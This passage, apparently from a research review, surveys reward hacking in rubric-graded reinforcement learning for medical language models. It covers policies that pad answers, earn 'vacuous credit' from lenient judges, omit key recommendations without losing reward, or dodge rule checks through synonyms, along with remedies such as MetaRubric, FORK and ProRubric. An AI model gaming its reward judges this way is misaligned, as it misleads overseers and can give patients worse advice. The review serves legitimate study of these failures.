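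All six test runs contained hacking, so the results do not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The planted features, such as self-congratulation, were also easy to recognise. The agent would need medical knowledge to notice, for example, that answers had stopped warning parents about aspirin. Wang and colleagues did not use the agent's findings to repair the reward, which they leave to later work.

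### Credit for missing content

A patient who has had a stent fitted asks how often to go for check-ups and whether the schedule depends on the region. One criterion requires the reply to ask where the patient lives. The reply says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met. Fan and Yoon (2026) call this "vacuous credit" in *MetaRubric*. It overlaps with two of the errors in Scale AI's experiment, where judges treated something implied as if it had been stated, or accepted a reply that mentioned the right topic without making the right claim.

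To measure the problem, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 training answers that had earned credit for a criterion. GPT-5.5 made two edited copies of each. One copy lacked the content the criterion required, and the other lacked only generic statements. Two judges then scored the originals and the copies.

| Judge | Credit kept after losing the required content | Credit kept after losing generic statements |
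|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Answers lost their credit from GPT-4o-mini only 11 percentage points more often when the required content was removed than when filler was removed. The judges may react more than this test suggests, because some of the 1,000 answers may have earned their credit wrongly and had no required content to remove. The result also depends on GPT-5.5 having deleted everything relevant.

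MetaRubric asks the judge for three scores on each criterion, all between 0 and 1. Satisfaction measures whether the answer meets the criterion, coverage whether it contains the required information or action, and support whether the evidence backs it up. The credit is the lowest of the three:

$$\rho = \min(u_{\text{sat}},\ u_{\text{cov}},\ u_{\text{sup}})$$

Suppose the criterion is "asks the baby's age" and the reply says "Fever can be more serious in younger babies." A judge might mistakenly give 0.9 for both satisfaction and support, but only 0.1 for coverage because the reply contains no question. The credit is then 0.1. But the same judge gives all three scores, so if it misses the lack of a question, it may also give full marks for coverage.

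The method also pairs each training question with a twin that changes one fact, such as the patient's age, and has its own rubric. Between training stages, the system gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy fails most often. It also rewrites vague criteria, so "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". For open-ended questions, a small reader model also answers multiple-choice questions using only the policy's reply, and the policy earns reward for each correct answer.

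All the tests were medical. With Qwen3-8B, ordinary GRPO raised the accuracy score on HealthBench Hard from 4.2 to 7.2, and MetaRubric raised it to 10.3. On PubMedQA, which has an answer key and so needs no judge, accuracy was 70.0% with GRPO and 76.8% with MetaRubric. But Dr. GRPO, a modified version of GRPO, reached 9.7 on HealthBench Hard and 76.4% on PubMedQA without MetaRubric. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, Dr. GRPO scored slightly higher than MetaRubric on HealthBench Hard (13.3 against 13.0). Fan and Yoon trained each configuration once, so gaps of this size may be due to chance.

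Dropping the coverage and support checks lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score by 1.2 points, while freezing the criteria's wording and weights lowered it by 3.2. Clearer and better-weighted criteria therefore seem to have helped more than the three scores did.

### Rubrics that reward only what an answer includes

Mahmoud and colleagues had left open whether giving more weight to absence criteria would stop answers from getting longer and less accurate. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tested this with the same policy and medical questions. GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's on 3.1% of questions with the original weights and on 8.5% with heavier absence criteria. With the heavier criteria, the trained model's answers were still almost four times as long as the untrained model's. Adding two general criteria, one against padding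 and one against errors, raised the preference rate only from 3.1% to 4.3%.

Their own method, FORK, checks every sentence of the answer. The ordinary rubric score becomes the recall, the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. To decide which sentences are necessary, the judge matches them to the criteria. Each criterion has one unit of credit, divided equally among the sentences that address it, so repetition earns nothing extra. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold, which the judge sets for each answer. The reward is the weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall:

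$$r = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\, P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

*P* is precision, *R* is recall, and a β above 1 gives recall more weight. GPT-5.4 graded the results on new medical questions.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Average length (characters) | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Ordinary rubric score | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Heavier absence criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 9,106 | 8.5% |
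| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

On HealthBench, GPT-5.4 preferred FORK's answers to the untrained model's on 74.1% of questions, compared with 7.1% for the ordinary reward. The 10.6% and 22.1% that the abstract gives as the starting points for these gains are actually from another method, OnlineRubrics.

The comparison favours FORK somewhat, because Ryu and colleagues used Scale AI's prompt, which favours the short, accurate answers that FORK trains for. With a different prompt, though, the win rates were even higher, at 85% and 89%.

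FORK defines "necessary" by the rubric, which is a more serious weakness for medicine. If no criterion mentions aspirin, a correct warning against giving it to a child counts as an unnecessary sentence and lowers the reward. The training judge's verdicts on necessity are also unreliable. On 40 sample answers, their correlation with the majority verdicts of three frontier models was only 0.53, compared with 0.70 for factual correctness.

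*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up separate criteria. In a weighted sum, an answer can miss the one decision that matters and make up the points on easier criteria. A policy trained on such a sum answered "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

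The proposed remedy, ProRubric, has a model sort each question's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here *q_i* is 1 if the answer complies with criterion *i*, and *w_k* is the total weight of group *k*. The model also rewrites each group as one description ending in a failure clause, which names something that voids the whole group, such as advice that would delay urgent care. ProMedical's safety veto is similar but applies to the whole answer.

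The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical questions and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro grade it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, and appropriateness is the score on the consensus criteria.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with a shorter length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
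| Same criteria, grouped but not rewritten | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none. The weighted sum is therefore part of the problem, but it can't be all of it, because ProRubric still ended 17 points below the untrained model, with answers more than three times as long. Adding material still earned points in groups that the answer had not yet completed.

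Two simpler methods did at least as well as ProRubric. The first gives one overall score for the whole rubric, which is the implicit aggregation that *Rubrics as Rewards* tested in 2025. It matched ProRubric on both measures without grouping. The second fine-tunes on RubricHub's sample answers, with no reinforcement learning. It reached an appropriateness of 66.3 and about the same overall HealthBench score as ProRubric (35.1 against 34.7). Its main drawback was a loss of 5.7 points on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, where ProRubric lost 0.1.

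*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also describes an inexpensive test that developers can run before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how each edit changed the reward. Naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points under the weighted sum and 2.2 under ProRubric. Recommending a needless, risky test raised it by 0.3 points under the sum and lowered it by 5.8 under ProRubric. But deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 2.2 points even under ProRubric, so a policy could keep the same reward by omitting that recommendation and naming one more item without explaining it.

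*Rubric Dropout* ignores a random share of the criteria at each training step but leaves the criteria themselves and the sum unchanged. All the answers in a GRPO group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The dropout is meant to keep a shortcut that satisfies one criterion from being rewarded every time. A variant drops similarly worded criteria together, because otherwise a near-duplicate may keep rewarding the same shortcut.

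The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade it on HealthBench Hard every 20 steps. Without dropout, the model's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. When half the criteria were dropped, the score peaked at 31.5% and averaged 30.1% over the same later steps. Dropout at that rate therefore slows the decline but barely raises the peak. A developer who can tell when to stop training, for instance by watching the self-internalization gap, would gain little from it. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower average than dropping none.

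### One answer under three rewards

Suppose the parent of the feverish infant gets a ten-sentence reply. One sentence names the emergency signs, two say to offer fluids, and one explains how to take a temperature. Five more discuss teething and vaccination, and the last recommends a cold bath. The reply never asks the baby's age. The rubric has four criteria and doesn't mention baths:

- asks the baby's age (3 points)
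- names the emergency signs (3 points)
- advises offering fluids (2 points)
- explains how to take a temperature (2 points)

Under the weighted sum, the reply earns 7 of 10 points, or 0.70.

ProRubric might put the first two criteria in an urgency group worth 6 points and the other two in a home-care group worth 4. The urgency group fails because the reply includes no question about the baby's age. The home-care group would count, but the cold bath triggers its failure clause, which rules out harmful measures, so the reward is 0.

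Under FORK, recall is 0.70. The sentences on emergency signs and temperature get a credit of 1 each, and the two on fluids get 0.5 each. With a threshold of 0.5, four of the ten sentences count as necessary. All four are correct, so precision is 0.40. With β = 1, the reward is 2 × 0.40 × 0.70 / (0.40 + 0.70) = 0.51.

The table adds two other replies. One is the same text without its last six sentences, and the other is two sentences that ask the baby's age and name the emergency signs.

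| Reply | Weighted sum | ProRubric | FORK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sentences, with padding and the cold bath | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| The same, without the last six sentences | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Two sentences: age and emergency signs | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The weighted sum ranks the two-sentence reply last and does not reward the policy for removing the cold bath. FORK and ProRubric both penalise the bath, but FORK scores the four-sentence reply highest and ProRubric the two-sentence reply. The four-sentence reply contains no question about the baby's age, but it still comes first under FORK because easy criteria can make up for a missed important one.

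### Checks against a fixed source

When a model writes a clinical note from a recorded consultation, the conversation can serve as the reference. In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, Jhaveri, Singh and colleagues (2025) used DocLens, a tool that evaluates individual claims. The reward combines the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports with the share of the conversation's claims that appear in the note. An invented symptom lowers the first share and an omitted allergy lowers the second, so the reward penalises both errors without a rubric or a doctor's reference note.

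Training with GRPO improved both measures on two sets of clinical conversations. DocLens supplied both the reward and these scores, so a separate evaluation by GPT-5 is more useful evidence. It also found fewer omissions and hallucinations in the notes after training. Jhaveri and colleagues point out that their test conversations were relatively clean. The method suits notes better than advice, because advice to a worried parent, for example, has to include facts that the parent never mentioned.

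Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Syndrome, Synergy, and Safety*, replaced the judge with a program that checks prescriptions in traditional Chinese medicine. The tradition has two lists of herb combinations to avoid, the Eighteen Incompatibilities and the Nineteen Mutual Antagonisms. A prescription starts with a score of 1 and loses 0.5 for a pair on the first list, 0.3 for a pair on the second, and 0.1 for a highly toxic herb. Licorice with the herb gan sui, for example, scores 0.5. The program also recognises alternative names for herbs, so a model can't evade a rule by using a synonym.

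The researchers used the program to build about 37,000 preference pairs for DPO. Each preferred prescription had a perfect score and had passed human review, and the rejected version was the same prescription with a forbidden herb added. They then gave ten models 53 prompts designed to provoke a violation. The share of prompts on which a model broke a rule fell for nine of the ten models, mostly by a few points. It fell from 11.5% to 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B and from 33.8% to 27.1% for Mistral-7B, but rose from 13.2% to 18.9% for Gemma 2-9B.

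After training, nine of the ten models still broke a rule on more than 18% of the prompts. Chen and colleagues suggest the artificial errors were too narrow to prepare the models for the test prompts. A clinic wouldn't have to rely on training for rules that a program can check. It could run the same program on every finished prescription and block every listed combination it recognises.

A third approach checks the reasoning that leads to an answer. In *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), a reward model scores each step of a diagnosis after retrieving relevant passages from clinical guidelines and other medical sources. Scoring each step can show where the reasoning went wrong, which a single score for the final answer cannot do. According to a page from the model-hosting company Featherless AI, the method was the first to take an 8-billion-parameter model above 80 on MedQA. MedQA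 has an answer key, so this result is little evidence of how well the method works for open-ended advice.

*Beyond Outcome Verification* uses a program instead of a model to do the checking. The task is to assess how far flaws in a medical study could have biased its result. Guidelines prescribe a sequence of questions and rules for this assessment, so the program can check each step. The F1 score was 6.5% higher than with a reward based only on the final label.

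Checking steps works best for errors that appear in the text. If a model prescribes a drug without first considering kidney function, every step it wrote may still agree with the guidelines, because the error is a step it left out. According to *MedPRMBench* (2026), earlier tests of step-checking models were based mainly on mathematics and did not cover medical failures such as skipped prerequisites and missed safety checks.

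Fixed sources are also of little use for judging communication and choices between reasonable options. Suppose an elderly man with an irregular heartbeat keeps falling. A blood thinner would lower his risk of a stroke but make a fall more dangerous. A program can check the dose and the interactions with his other drugs, but not whether the reply explained the choice in words he understood or gave enough weight to his fear of bleeding. A policy rewarded only by such checks could neglect these qualities, so developers would still need a judge for them.

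### Costs of the remedies

Most of the remedies give the judge more work. The medical answers FORK sampled from untrained models averaged 18 sentences, and RubricHub's medical questions have about 26 criteria. The judge must therefore consider about 470 pairs of sentences and criteria for one answer, compared with 26 verdicts under an ordinary rubric, and then check each sentence for errors. It can handle many pairs in one request, but GRPO repeats this for all 16 answers to each question. MetaRubric triples the number of scores per criterion. ProRubric needs only two to five verdicts per answer after a model has grouped the criteria once, though each verdict is harder. ProRubric did not measure the judge's cost. Rubric dropout adds no judge calls.

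FORK also made answers less complete. With β = 1, they met 32.5% of the criteria by weight, compared with 35.7% under the ordinary reward. Setting β to 1.25 restored recall to 35.8% but lowered precision from 53.2% to 49.0%. ProRubric lost no coverage on HealthBench, but both methods scored below the ordinary rubric reward on ResearchQA, a science benchmark that rewards breadth. A patient who asks for every treatment option might similarly be worse off with a policy trained to be selective.

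The dependence on other models as judges is the hardest problem to remove. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied most of the evidence that these remedies work, and judges can disagree sharply. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges without a rubric compared the untrained model with one trained on a weighted sum. On medical questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of comparisons and GPT-5.6 Luna in 94%. On science questions, the figures were 1% and 90%. The two judges also disagreed about whether ProRubric's medical answers were better than the untrained model's. The paper leaves studies with human raters to future work.
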